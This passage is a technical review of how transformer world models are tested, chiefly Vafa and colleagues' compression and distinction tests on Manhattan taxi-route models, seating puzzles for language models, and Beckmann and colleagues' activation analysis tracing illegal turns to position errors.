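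The taxi data can also hide failures in rare states. Beckmann and colleagues report that training rides start 9 moves from their destination, so a taxi is rarely still far away late in a ride. Only 0.1% of the states the model meets in its usual data are at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination. A model could fail in all of them and still score 99.9%. When Beckmann and colleagues asked for routes between points a median of 32 moves apart, the share of such states rose to 5.4%.

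A test on familiar prefixes can also fail to rank models. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained transformers on the taxi data in four ways. All four scored 100% on the next-move test, which used held-out rides of the same kind as the training data, but their compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models that made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on test games, but found legal sequences that led every model to make an illegal move.

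## Measuring whether a model merges and separates histories correctly

The next-move test checks one history at a time, and only one token ahead. Vafa and colleagues propose two tests that compare pairs of histories over longer continuations. The compression test checks that the model accepts the same suffixes after two prefixes that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses two prefixes that lead to different states, and checks that the suffixes the model accepts after one but not the other are the right ones.

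### Comparing the model's boundary with the true one

Both tests use the Myhill–Nerode boundary. For two states p and q, the true boundary Bᵂ(p, q) is the set of shortest suffixes that are legal from p but not from q. A tester cannot see a model's states, so the model's boundary Bᵐ(s, t) is defined on two prefixes, s and t. It is the set of suffixes that the model accepts after s but, after t, rejects only at the last token.

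Suppose s leads to p and t leads to q. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that also separates the two prefixes for the model:

recall = |Bᵂ(p, q) ∩ (Lᵐ(s) \ Lᵐ(t))| / |Bᵂ(p, q)|

Here Lᵐ(s) \ Lᵐ(t) is the set of suffixes that the model accepts after s but not after t, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that separates the two states in the true world:

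precision = |Bᵐ(s, t) ∩ (Lᵂ(p) \ Lᵂ(q))| / |Bᵐ(s, t)|

The distinction test reports precision and recall, averaged over pairs of different states. In the compression test, p and q are the same state, so the true boundary is empty and recall would be zero divided by zero. Precision is 0 if the model's boundary contains any suffix, because no suffix is both legal and illegal from the same state. If the model's boundary is empty, as it should be, Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1, so each pair of prefixes either passes or fails.

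### Running the tests

Computing a model's whole boundary would mean running the network on exponentially many suffixes, so the tests rely on samples. With the true map of Manhattan at hand, a tester runs the compression test on a taxi model like this:

1. Pick a current intersection and a destination uniformly at random. Together they are the state.
2. Pick a route length at random and walk that many steps backwards from the current intersection along random streets. Do this twice. Read forwards, the walks are two routes of equal length to the same intersection. With the origin and destination written in front, they become the prefixes s and t.
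3. Sample M = 30 continuations from the model after s, each running to the end of the ride. Never draw a token whose probability is at or below the acceptance threshold, ε = 0.01.
4. Run the model on t followed by each continuation. The pair passes if every token in all 30 clears the threshold again.
5. Average over the pairs for each state, then over states.

The routes must be short enough that the full ride can reach its destination in under 100 moves, because the training data contain no rides of 100 moves or more. The test also excludes any prefix containing a token that the model would reject, so it does not penalize a model for rejecting a legal history.

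For the distinction test, the tester picks two different states, p and q, and a prefix leading to each, s and t. The tester uses the map to find every boundary suffix of up to k = 5 tokens, and recall is the share of these that the model accepts after s and rejects after t. To measure precision, the tester again samples 30 continuations after s. If the model rejects one of them after t, the tester cuts it off at the first rejected token to get a suffix in the model's boundary. Precision is the share of these suffixes that are legal from p and illegal from q according to the map. Vafa and colleagues average over 1,000 pairs of states and report similar results for larger k.

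Othello needs a different way of finding prefixes. Vafa and colleagues simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of the games reached by different moves. Nearly all such boards come from the opening because random games soon diverge. The Othello compression test therefore covers little of the later game.

Step 2 pairs only routes of equal length, which also limits what the test can detect. In the corridor, RLR and RRL both end in cell 2 after three moves, so they could form a pair. R also ends in cell 2, but the test would never compare it with RRL. A model whose predictions depended on the number of moves as well as the cell could pass every time.

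The five-token limit matters for taxis because the end token is the only token whose legality depends on the destination. A random destination is usually much more than five moves away, so recall hardly tests whether the model keeps track of the destination. The compression test would not detect a model that ignored the destination either, since the model would ignore it after both prefixes. The next-move test does detect such a model if it predicts the end token in the wrong place.

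### Why a model has to pass both

A model of the corridor that always allows both moves accepts every suffix after every prefix, so its boundary is always empty. It scores 1 on compression, since it never treats two routes to the same cell differently. Its distinction recall is 0, because it accepts LL from both cell 2 and cell 3. The uniform model of cumulative Connect-4, which scored above 99% on next moves, also has a distinction recall of 0 for every pair of different boards.

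A model can also be consistent and have the wrong map. Suppose a model tracks the walker perfectly but in a corridor of five cells. It treats all routes to a cell alike, so its compression score is 1. With suffixes of up to four moves, it does as follows on cells 2 and 3:

| States compared | True boundary | Model's boundary | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = cell 3, q = cell 2 | LL, LRLL, RLLL | LL, LRLL, RLLL | 1 | 1 |
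| p = cell 2, q = cell 3 | RR, LRRR, RLRR | RRR | 0 | 0 |

The model places the left wall correctly, so suffixes that hit this wall separate the cells correctly. But it places the right wall one cell too far to the right. It therefore accepts RR from both cells and separates them only by RRR, which is actually illegal from both. Its recall over all twelve ordered pairs of different cells is exactly one half.

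The random-walk taxi model shows the opposite combination, scoring at least 0.99 on both distinction measures but only 0.68 on compression. Part of this difference may come from the length of the continuations each test uses. Distinction recall uses continuations of at most five tokens, whereas those in the compression test run to the end of a ride, which can take dozens of moves. When Vafa and colleagues limited the compression test to single-token continuations, the same model scored 100%, compared with about 50% for full-length ones.

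### What the threshold decides

Both tests depend on when a token counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues repeated them on the random-walk taxi model with four thresholds:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A high threshold is close to the probabilities of many legal moves. If a turn has probability 0.11 after one prefix and 0.09 after the other, the pair fails at ε = 0.1, even though the model's predictions after the two histories are almost the same. With a threshold of one in a million, even illegal turns often exceed it. The model then accepts nearly everything and starts to resemble the corridor model that always allows both moves.

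The model does not score perfectly on both tests at any of the four thresholds, so the finding that it has not fully recovered the map does not depend on choosing 0.01. However, the choice of threshold affects how large the failure looks. At 0.0001, the model appears to fall somewhat short on compression and almost nowhere else. The model trained on shortest paths does badly at every threshold, with distinction recall never above 0.29.

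The compression score of 0.46 also differs from the 0.68 in the paper's main results, although both use ε = 0.01. The standard errors are 0.06 and 0.02, so random sampling of states is unlikely to explain the gap. Beckmann and colleagues reran the original code on this model and got 0.524. Small differences between two models' compression scores therefore mean little unless both scores come from the same run.

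A more basic problem is that a tester using a threshold cannot distinguish an impossible move from one that is rare in the training data. Suppose walkers in the corridor turn back from cells 2 and 3 only once in 200 steps. A perfect predictor of their walks gives L a probability of 0.005 there, so a tester using ε = 0.01 counts L as illegal under the model. The model passes the compression test because its predictions depend only on the cell. But it rejects LL from cell 3, and its recall for cells 3 and 2 is 0.

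Random-walk data reduce the problem but do not remove it. The simulated taxi picks each available street with equal probability, but every prefix includes the destination and every ride has fewer than 100 moves. Late in a ride, a turn away from a distant destination may leave too few moves to arrive, in which case no training ride would include it. That turn is still legal in the true automaton, because its states do not record how many moves are left.

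The confusion is worse with expert games. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a chess model trained to predict the next token of such games cannot separate illegal moves from bad ones, since neither appears in them. They call the threshold "ad hoc" and avoid it by checking only the move the model chooses. Their method can prove that a model sometimes breaks the rules, but it does not test whether the model allows every legal move.

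Vafa and colleagues also tried two acceptance rules that are common in text generation. Under top-k acceptance, a token is accepted if it is among the k most probable (this k is not the suffix length). For k = 1, 2 and 4, the random-walk taxi model scores 0.40, 0.21 and 0.64 on compression and 0.30, 0.73 and 0.51 on recall. These scores are hard to interpret because even a perfect model can fail under this rule. The corridor has one legal move in cells 1 and 4 and two in the others, so k = 1 always rejects a legal move in the middle cells and k = 2 always accepts an illegal one at the ends.

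Top-p acceptance adapts to the number of legal moves by accepting the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p. When moves are chosen evenly and p = 0.9, it accepts exactly the legal moves in every cell of the corridor. On the taxi model, compression rises from 0.16 at p = 0.9 to 0.54 at 0.99 and 0.73 at 0.999, while distinction recall is 0.94, 1.00 and 1.00. So under this rule too, the model separates histories well but merges them incompletely.

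### How errors add up to a score

A pair fails if the model rejects even one token in any of the 30 continuations. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would fail. With continuations of 50 moves, that is about one rejected token in 2,200. A model that almost always treats the two histories alike could therefore have a compression score of 0.5.

Real failures are less evenly spread across pairs. For the shortest-path model, the compression score was 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. If every pair had the same chance of failing at each continuation, a score of 0.14 with 10 samples would have fallen to about 0.003 with 30. Most pairs seem to fail within the first few continuations, while a minority seem to pass however many the tester draws. At least for this model, it is therefore reasonable to read the score as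 the share of pairs treated consistently.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, define compression as the fraction of continuations that clear the threshold, but they probably scored whole pairs, as Vafa and colleagues did. Under the stated definition, a pair with one bad continuation out of 30 would get almost full marks, yet their shortest-path transformer scores only 0.108, in line with the 0.10 and 0.19 from the two runs by Vafa and colleagues. The uncertainty they report, 0.011, is also about what 1,000 pass-or-fail trials would produce.

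Sampling also makes the test more lenient because the tester draws continuations only after s and never checks what else the model would accept after t. Suppose a corridor model predicts correctly after RLR but allows everything after RRL. If s is RLR, every sampled continuation also passes after RRL, so the test could find the error only if the prefixes were swapped. Since the order is random, the test misses a one-sided error of this kind about half the time. Drawing 30 continuations from each prefix would fix this but take twice as much computation.

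Sampling can also miss rare continuations. If only one first token distinguishes the two prefixes, and the model gives it a probability of 0.011 after s, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of the 30 samples starts with it. Vafa and colleagues therefore describe the measured compression score as an upper bound on the true one.

The distinction test is lenient for a different reason, because it picks its states at random. Beckmann and colleagues sort Manhattan's intersections into 104 groups by which moves are legal, so two random intersections will often allow different next moves. Harder pairs, which allow the same moves for several steps, make up only part of the average. A tester could sample pairs with the same legal next moves and report their scores separately.

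### Unfamiliar rides

Choosing states uniformly also produces rides unlike those in training, because most random destinations are far away. To measure the effect on the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-move routes, each pair ending at a shared intersection, and changed only the destination token. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away, 0.700 at 31 to 45 moves, and 0.167 at 61 to 99 moves.

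Continuations to distant destinations are also longer, with a median of 17 moves for the nearest group and 85 for the farthest. Over the same range, the rate of illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that pairs mostly fail because the full ride is difficult, and that the model has usually not confused the two histories at the point where the routes meet.

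These failures still count against recovery. But despite the compression test's name, a low score does not establish that the model failed to merge two histories into one state, because the model could merge them correctly and lose track of the taxi 40 moves later. Reporting compression by destination distance or suffix length would help separate the two problems.

### Seating puzzles for language models

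The tests need token probabilities, which the companies behind many large language models do not provide. These models also often reason in writing before they answer, and a tester cannot add up the probabilities of every possible line of reasoning. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a version that prompts a model to judge whether a new statement is compatible with the statements so far. The model's yes-or-no answer replaces the threshold.

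One test uses a seating puzzle with three people, A, B and C, and three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only the arrangement A, B, C. So do the statements "C is in seat 3" and "A is in seat 1". Both pairs therefore lead to the same state, and after either pair a model should accept "A is two seats away from C" and reject "B is in seat 3".

For the compression test, the tester picks a state by drawing up to two random statements. The tester then builds two different lists of statements that lead to that state and tries the same five further statements after each list. Each further statement is drawn half the time from those valid in that state and half the time from all possible statements. The pair fails if the model accepts any of the five after one list and rejects it after the other. For distinction recall, the tester computes the true boundary between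 two states and tries five statements from it. Vafa and colleagues did not measure precision because it would have taken too many queries. For comparison, they also gave the models ordinary puzzles in which the statements fix everyone's seat.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary puzzles | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
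| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every ordinary puzzle but gave consistent answers for only 21% of the states. According to the paper's text, every model scored below 40% on compression, but its table lists Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 0.53. Scores were similar on puzzles with five people.

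Here too, occasional mistakes lower the score substantially. A model that judged 95% of statements correctly, with random errors, would score about 0.61 on compression, because each pair involves ten judgments. On the same assumption, GPT-4's 0.21 corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. That is high for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, but the model would still be right about most statements. Random guessing would score 0.03 on compression and 0.25 on recall.

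GPT-3.5 is another example of why both scores are needed. It scores higher than GPT-4 on compression (0.33 to 0.21), but its recall is lower than a coin flip's. A model that gives one answer most of the time would produce this pattern, because it would often give the same answer after two histories that lead to the same state, but would seldom distinguish histories that lead to different states.

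Misreading "valid" as "must be true" instead of "could be true" would lower a model's recall, because many statements in the boundary are possible but not certain. It would not explain the low compression scores. Whether a statement must be true also depends only on the arrangements that remain, so a model that made this mistake consistently would still score 1 on compression.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and no retest of the seating puzzle on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The later studies that reuse the compression test, by Teoh and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues, and Beckmann and colleagues, all apply it to taxi routes. The scores above therefore don't show how current language models would do.

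*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) gives newer models a related task. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, write out world models with explicit players, states, actions and transitions. The paper compares each world model with a reference model, but only up to three transitions from the start. The scores can also change when a generated model splits one state into two or merges two into one, even if the overall behavior stays the same. A comparison based on Nerode equivalence would ignore harmless splits. Writing down correct rules is also a different skill from applying them consistently across many separate prompts, which the seating puzzle tests.

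## Applying the tests to taxi routes in Manhattan

The largest experiment by Vafa and colleagues uses a world whose map is public, so they could check every turn a model makes. They took New York taxi records from January to March 2014, kept the rides within Manhattan, and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running in one direction from one intersection to the next. A typical intersection has two exits. Each street has one of eight compass labels, and no two exits from the same intersection share a label. Each state pairs an intersection with a destination, so the world has about 21 million states.

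### Three kinds of route

The taxi records give the endpoints of each ride but not the route, so Vafa and colleagues generated routes in three ways. For the first training set, they joined each pickup and drop-off by the shortest path. For the second, they did the same on 50 altered maps, in which they lengthened every street by a random amount, on average the street's own length, to imitate traffic. The third set consists of random walks and does not use the taxi records. Each walk starts at a random intersection and follows random streets, and its endpoint becomes the destination.

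| Training routes | Number of routes | Tokens | Network analysed | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 layers, 89 million parameters | until it began to overfit |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters | 1 |

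They trained networks of both sizes on each set and analysed whichever network predicted held-out routes better. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data.

All three models give good directions. On origin-destination pairs they had not seen in training, between 96% and 99% of their routes were legal and reached the destination. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

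### Scores on the tests

| Training routes | Next-move test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-move scores of all three models round to 1.00, although none is perfect. The position probe, a linear classifier that predicts the taxi's current intersection from the last layer, also does well on all three. Only the compression and distinction tests show a large difference between the random-walk model and the other two.

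These figures come from the revised paper. The first preprint of *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, from June 2024, gave compression scores of 0.19, 0.07 and 0.68. The revised 0.50 for the random-walk model is closer to the 0.46 and 0.524 from the other runs of the test, so it should replace the 0.68.

The shortest-path model has low distinction recall partly because of its training data. There is usually only one shortest path to a given destination, so even a perfect predictor of these routes would give many legal turns a probability below the acceptance threshold.

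This does not account for the compression score of 0.10, because the shortest way onward depends only on the current intersection and the destination. However, the test reaches each state by random routes, and a model trained on shortest paths has rarely seen such routes. Vafa and colleagues also found that this model's compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

The random-walk model's compression score is perfect for single-token continuations, so the disagreements that lower it to 0.50 appear more than one token after the two routes meet.

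Random walks likely work better because their routes are more varied. They use every exit of an intersection, including those that lead away from the destination, whereas even the noisy shortest paths leave out many legal turns. The amount of training does not explain the difference. The two networks are the same size, and over five passes the noisy-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model.

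### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from unexpected turns. The model chooses its most probable turn at each step, but with some probability the tester replaces it with another legal one. In a random detour, the replacement is any legal turn. In an adversarial detour, it is the legal turn that the model ranks lowest. The tester only forces turns that leave a way to reach the destination in under 100 moves. The table gives the share of rides that stayed legal and arrived:

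| Detours | Training routes | 0% of moves | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
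| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model seems to fail on nearly every ride with even one forced detour. Held-out shortest-path rides average about 39 moves, so if each move has a 1% chance of a detour, about two-thirds of rides have none. With adversarial detours at this rate, the model completed 66% of rides, close to the share expected to have no detour.

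News coverage made the result sound more general than it was. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that accuracy falls to 67% "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". The experiment gave each move a 1% chance of a forced turn rather than closing streets, and 67% was the shortest-path model's score in the first preprint. MIT also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the random-walk model still completed 93% of rides when adversarial detours replaced half its moves.

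Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to incoherent world models, but their comparison does not separate that cause from the effects of training data. After a forced turn, the history is usually no longer the beginning of a shortest path, so the shortest-path model has to continue from a kind of history it was not trained on. A model could represent every street correctly and still fail there. The random-walk model has the best scores and handles detours best, but its training data also contain many turns away from the destination. The other two models do badly on both, so they add little evidence of a link between the scores and detour performance.

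The random-walk model's weakness also depends on how long it trains. Teoh and colleagues trained a narrower 48-layer network, with 88 million parameters, for six passes through the same random walks, because performance had not levelled off after one. With random detours on 75% of moves, 85% of its rides were valid, compared with 74% for the original model. Part of the gain may come from easier rides, because they tested only origins and destinations at most 50 moves apart. They set this limit because longer rides also test planning, and a failure to plan could look like an error in the map.

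### Drawing the map implied by the routes

The scores do not show what a model's errors look like on the ground. Vafa and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that turns a set of generated rides into a street map. It places all 4,580 intersections at their true locations, starts with no streets, and processes the rides one at a time:

1. Start at the ride's origin and read its first direction.
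2. If the map already has an exit in that direction, follow it.
3. If it does not, but the real city does, add the real street and follow it.
4. If the real city has no such exit either, add a false street with that label. Among the nearby intersections, choose the one from which the ride can continue longest before the next problem.
5. Repeat for each direction. Abandon the ride if it needs a new exit at an intersection that already has the maximum number, or if it ends anywhere but its destination.

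The algorithm allows each intersection only one exit per direction. The main version also limits each intersection to four exits, the true maximum in Manhattan, and each false street to half a mile. If all the rides it receives are valid, the algorithm draws only real streets.

For each model, they sampled 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections that a taxi could connect in under 100 moves. These rides were harder than the earlier ones. About 25% of the shortest-path model's rides were invalid, as were 35% of the noisy-path model's and 20% of the random-walk model's. All three maps contained many false streets. Some had impossible orientations, such as a street labeled northwest that runs east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. Allowing eight exits or distances of up to a mile did not make the maps coherent.

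In the main version, the algorithm also had to leave out 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 rides (31%) because it could not fit them, although only about 20% were invalid. This may be because false streets had used up an intersection's four exits before a later ride needed a real one.

A false street stays on the map once the algorithm draws it, so the map looks worse as the number of rides grows. Another check in the paper used maps drawn from 50,000 rides with origins and destinations like those in training. These maps were incoherent even though more than 95% of the rides were valid. But an error rate just under 5% would still mean almost 2,500 invalid rides, about twice as many as in the random-walk model's original map.

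### What the reconstruction assumes

Even a model with the right map might sometimes output a wrong direction. To test whether such errors could explain the false streets, Vafa and colleagues took valid rides and corrupted some of them by changing one direction at random. For the comparison with the random-walk model, they corrupted 20% of the rides to match that model's share of invalid rides. The map built from these rides was much closer to the real one than the model's map was. From this and the test scores, they concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

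The control may have contained more illegal turns than the model's rides. When Beckmann and colleagues sampled rides from the random-walk model in the same way, 81% reached their destination and only 8.5% contained an illegal move. Many of the failed rides followed real streets but did not arrive. Isolated errors of this kind therefore do not explain the model's map well.

But the control covers only one kind of error that a model with the right map can make. It changes a single direction in a ride, so every later turn is still correct from the true next intersection. When the algorithm reaches the changed direction, it can usually connect the false street to that intersection and fit the rest of the ride. The false street then has the wrong label but connects two intersections that a real street already joins.

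A model that loses track of the taxi's position makes a different kind of error. In the corridor, a model with the right walls might place the walker in cell 3 after RRR, allow a fourth R, and then continue with LLL. The reconstruction algorithm starts from the walker's true position, cell 4, which has no exit to the right, so it has to add one. LLL is legal only from cell 4, so the false street must lead from cell 4 back to itself. This street is in neither the corridor nor the model's version of it.

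The long false streets in the reconstructed maps could appear because the model has the taxi's position wrong. Its later turns would then fit some other intersection, possibly several blocks away. The reconstruction algorithm has no way to represent a wrong position, so it attributes every illegal turn to a wrong street. It would have to add a false street from the taxi's true position to a place where the later turns are legal. If no intersection within half a mile fits the rest of the ride, it would have to add more false streets.

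A closer control would keep the true map but move the taxi to another intersection partway through some rides without recording the jump. If the map reconstructed from these rides resembled the one reconstructed from the model's, the false streets would no longer be evidence that the model has a wrong map. The model would still fail the definition of recovery because it allows illegal turns, whatever their cause. Beckmann and colleagues raise the same objection to the reconstruction and look for the map in the network's activations instead.

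## What lies inside the taxi model that failed the tests

The random-walk model may make illegal turns because it learned the wrong streets, or because it learned the right ones and loses track of where the taxi is. To find out which, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They found an accurate map of Manhattan inside it and traced most of the illegal turns to errors in tracking the taxi's position.

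### Finding the map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues computed a direction for each intersection. They averaged the network's activations, 1,600 numbers per layer, over all visits to that intersection across many rides, then subtracted the overall average. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the held-out rides. For the worst intersection, it was correct on 78% of visits.

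The "teleportation test" checks whether the network uses these directions when it predicts moves. It involves two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it, say east from X and north from T. Once the taxi has driven to X, the experimenter subtracts X's direction from the activations at layer 11 and adds T's. If the network uses this signal to choose its move, it should now go north. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections that allowed the test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, it worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% with no edit.

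A map must also show which streets leave each intersection and where they lead. Feeding the average activations for an intersection through the network's output step recovers the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the network also represents where each move leads, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict the next intersection. They fitted the probes on three-quarters of the intersections. On the rest, the probes predicted the correct next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi did not make.

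Manhattan's regular grid may have helped the probes, because a rule such as "shift one block north" carries over from one intersection to another. Another test avoids this problem by leaving the computation to the network. The experimenter adds an intersection's direction to the activations, feeds in a move, and checks which intersection's direction grows most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. On a smaller random-walk network, it ranked in the top five for only 39.7%, although the probes still scored 81.9%. The evidence that the network represents the correct intersection and the legal moves is therefore stronger than the evidence that it represents where every street leads.

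The activations also show whether the network stores a running position or recounts the moves at each step, which sequence tests cannot show. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position signal from the activations at earlier moves cut the accuracy of the position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the record of the moves themselves left it at 99.0%. The taxi model therefore mostly updates a running position. It uses several recent positions to do so, since accuracy was 60.0% when only the last one was kept and 91.7% when the last six were kept.

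To find a route, the model uses a signal for the direction of the destination, separate from the map and its current position. Beckmann and colleagues call this signal a goal compass. When they removed it, over 99% of moves remained legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

### Why a correct map still produces illegal turns

The network has to represent about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers, and no more than 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another. In practice, 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation between the intersections' directions. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is 48° from its nearest neighbour's, so a signal for the true intersection also registers as a signal for that neighbour at about two-thirds of the strength.

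This makes the position reading vulnerable to noise. Let w be the strength of the true intersection's signal, c the cosine of the angle between its direction and a wrong intersection's, and r whatever other activity points in the wrong direction. The wrong intersection's signal is cw + r, so it overtakes the true one when

r > (1 − c)w.

When w falls, less noise is enough to cause an error, and the error can involve a less similar intersection. For a wrong intersection with almost no overlap (c = 0.08), an error requires r to exceed 468 when w is 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restore weak signals in their repairs. When w is 171, the median in the worst group of failures, r only has to exceed 157.

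The position signal is weaker when the destination is far away, when the route is improbable, and when many other intersections have similar directions. It usually grows stronger as a ride goes on, but it drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Training rides almost never reach this situation, but 57.4% of the illegal moves occur there in the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated between distant points. Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, and changing nothing else, weakened the signal in 86.5% of cases, but they could not establish why distance has this effect.

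Many position errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of the group with the same legal moves than to any other group's average. If the network confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move is still legal, and it can then use the record of earlier positions to correct the error. On the generated rides, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal at 1.52% of steps. In about two-thirds of these cases, the correct intersection had the strongest signal again within five moves.

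Apart from the end token, these groups are the blocks that Moore's method produces in its first round. The order of learning is also similar. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on the random walks and tested it during training. After 3,000 of 300,000 updates, the network had the exact legal moves for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably read the position at only 22% of them. That figure rose to 99.6% by the end of training.

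They also examined the activations just before each of 1,681 illegal moves. As a check on the cause, they cleared the noise, meaning that they removed all activity among the position directions except the true intersection's signal:

| Before the illegal move | Share of cases | Illegal-move probability removed by clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping direction has the strongest signal | 25% | 80% |
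| The true intersection has the strongest signal, but wrong ones still promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little or no overlap has the strongest signal | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop the ride is active and the position noise is high | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the network sampled an illegal move by chance, even though it had given all illegal moves together a probability below 0.1%.

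The same errors explain many of the failures on detours. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the adversarial test on 10,000 rides, with a 75% chance of a detour at each move. About a quarter of the rides ended in an illegal move. One forced turn weakened the position signal no more than an ordinary turn did, which is evidence against the idea that detours expose gaps in the map. But forced turns usually lead away from the destination, and a long run of them leaves the taxi far from it late in the ride. As before, clearing the noise made illegal moves less likely, while random edits of the same size reduced their probability by at most 9%.

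### What a failed compression pair shows

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, of which 94 failed. The position reading was correct at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs. When they moved only the destination, the reading was still correct for both routes in 419 of 420 cases, but the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167 as the destination got farther away. They therefore attribute most failures to the difficulty of the rest of the ride.

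However, difficulty alone cannot make a pair fail, because every sampled token has already cleared the acceptance threshold after one route. If the network's activations were identical after the other route, it would give each token the same probability as before, and the pair would pass even if every continuation were illegal. Something like this happens early in training. After 200 updates, the smaller network completed only 1.8% of rides without an illegal move, yet it scored 0.404 on compression.

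A failed pair therefore shows that some difference between the two histories persisted after the routes met and changed a later prediction. This can happen even though the position readings are correct, because those readings show only that both sets of activations are closest to the same intersection's average, and the activations can differ in many other ways. The network also keeps the activations from earlier moves and uses them later, so the two routes can keep affecting its predictions differently. A likely explanation for both sets of results is that these differences are harmless while the position signal is strong but can change a prediction when it is weak.

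To test how much the weak signal matters, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move:

| Measure | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Generated rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detours completed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

Reinforcement prevented about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves but only about a third of the compression failures. Similarly, the smaller random-walk network trained by Teoh and colleagues made an illegal move on 3.3% of rides, compared with 8.5% for the larger network, but its compression score was almost the same, at 0.523. Position errors therefore probably explain only some of the compression failures. The acceptance threshold may account for some of the rest, since the score rose when Vafa and colleagues lowered the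 threshold.

Vafa and colleagues are right that the model has not recovered the world in their sense, since Nerode equivalence covers continuations of every length. Reinforcement does not change this conclusion, because the experimenter supplies the correct position, and even then the model fails many pairs. But neither the low compression score nor the reconstructed map is good evidence that this model learned the wrong streets. The activations suggest that it learned nearly all of them correctly but sometimes applies that knowledge to the wrong position.

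### The models trained on shortest paths

This defence does not extend to the model trained on shortest paths. The two papers' results at first appear to conflict on whether that model represents the taxi's position at all. Vafa and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 0.91, while Beckmann and colleagues report a position accuracy of only 0.19.

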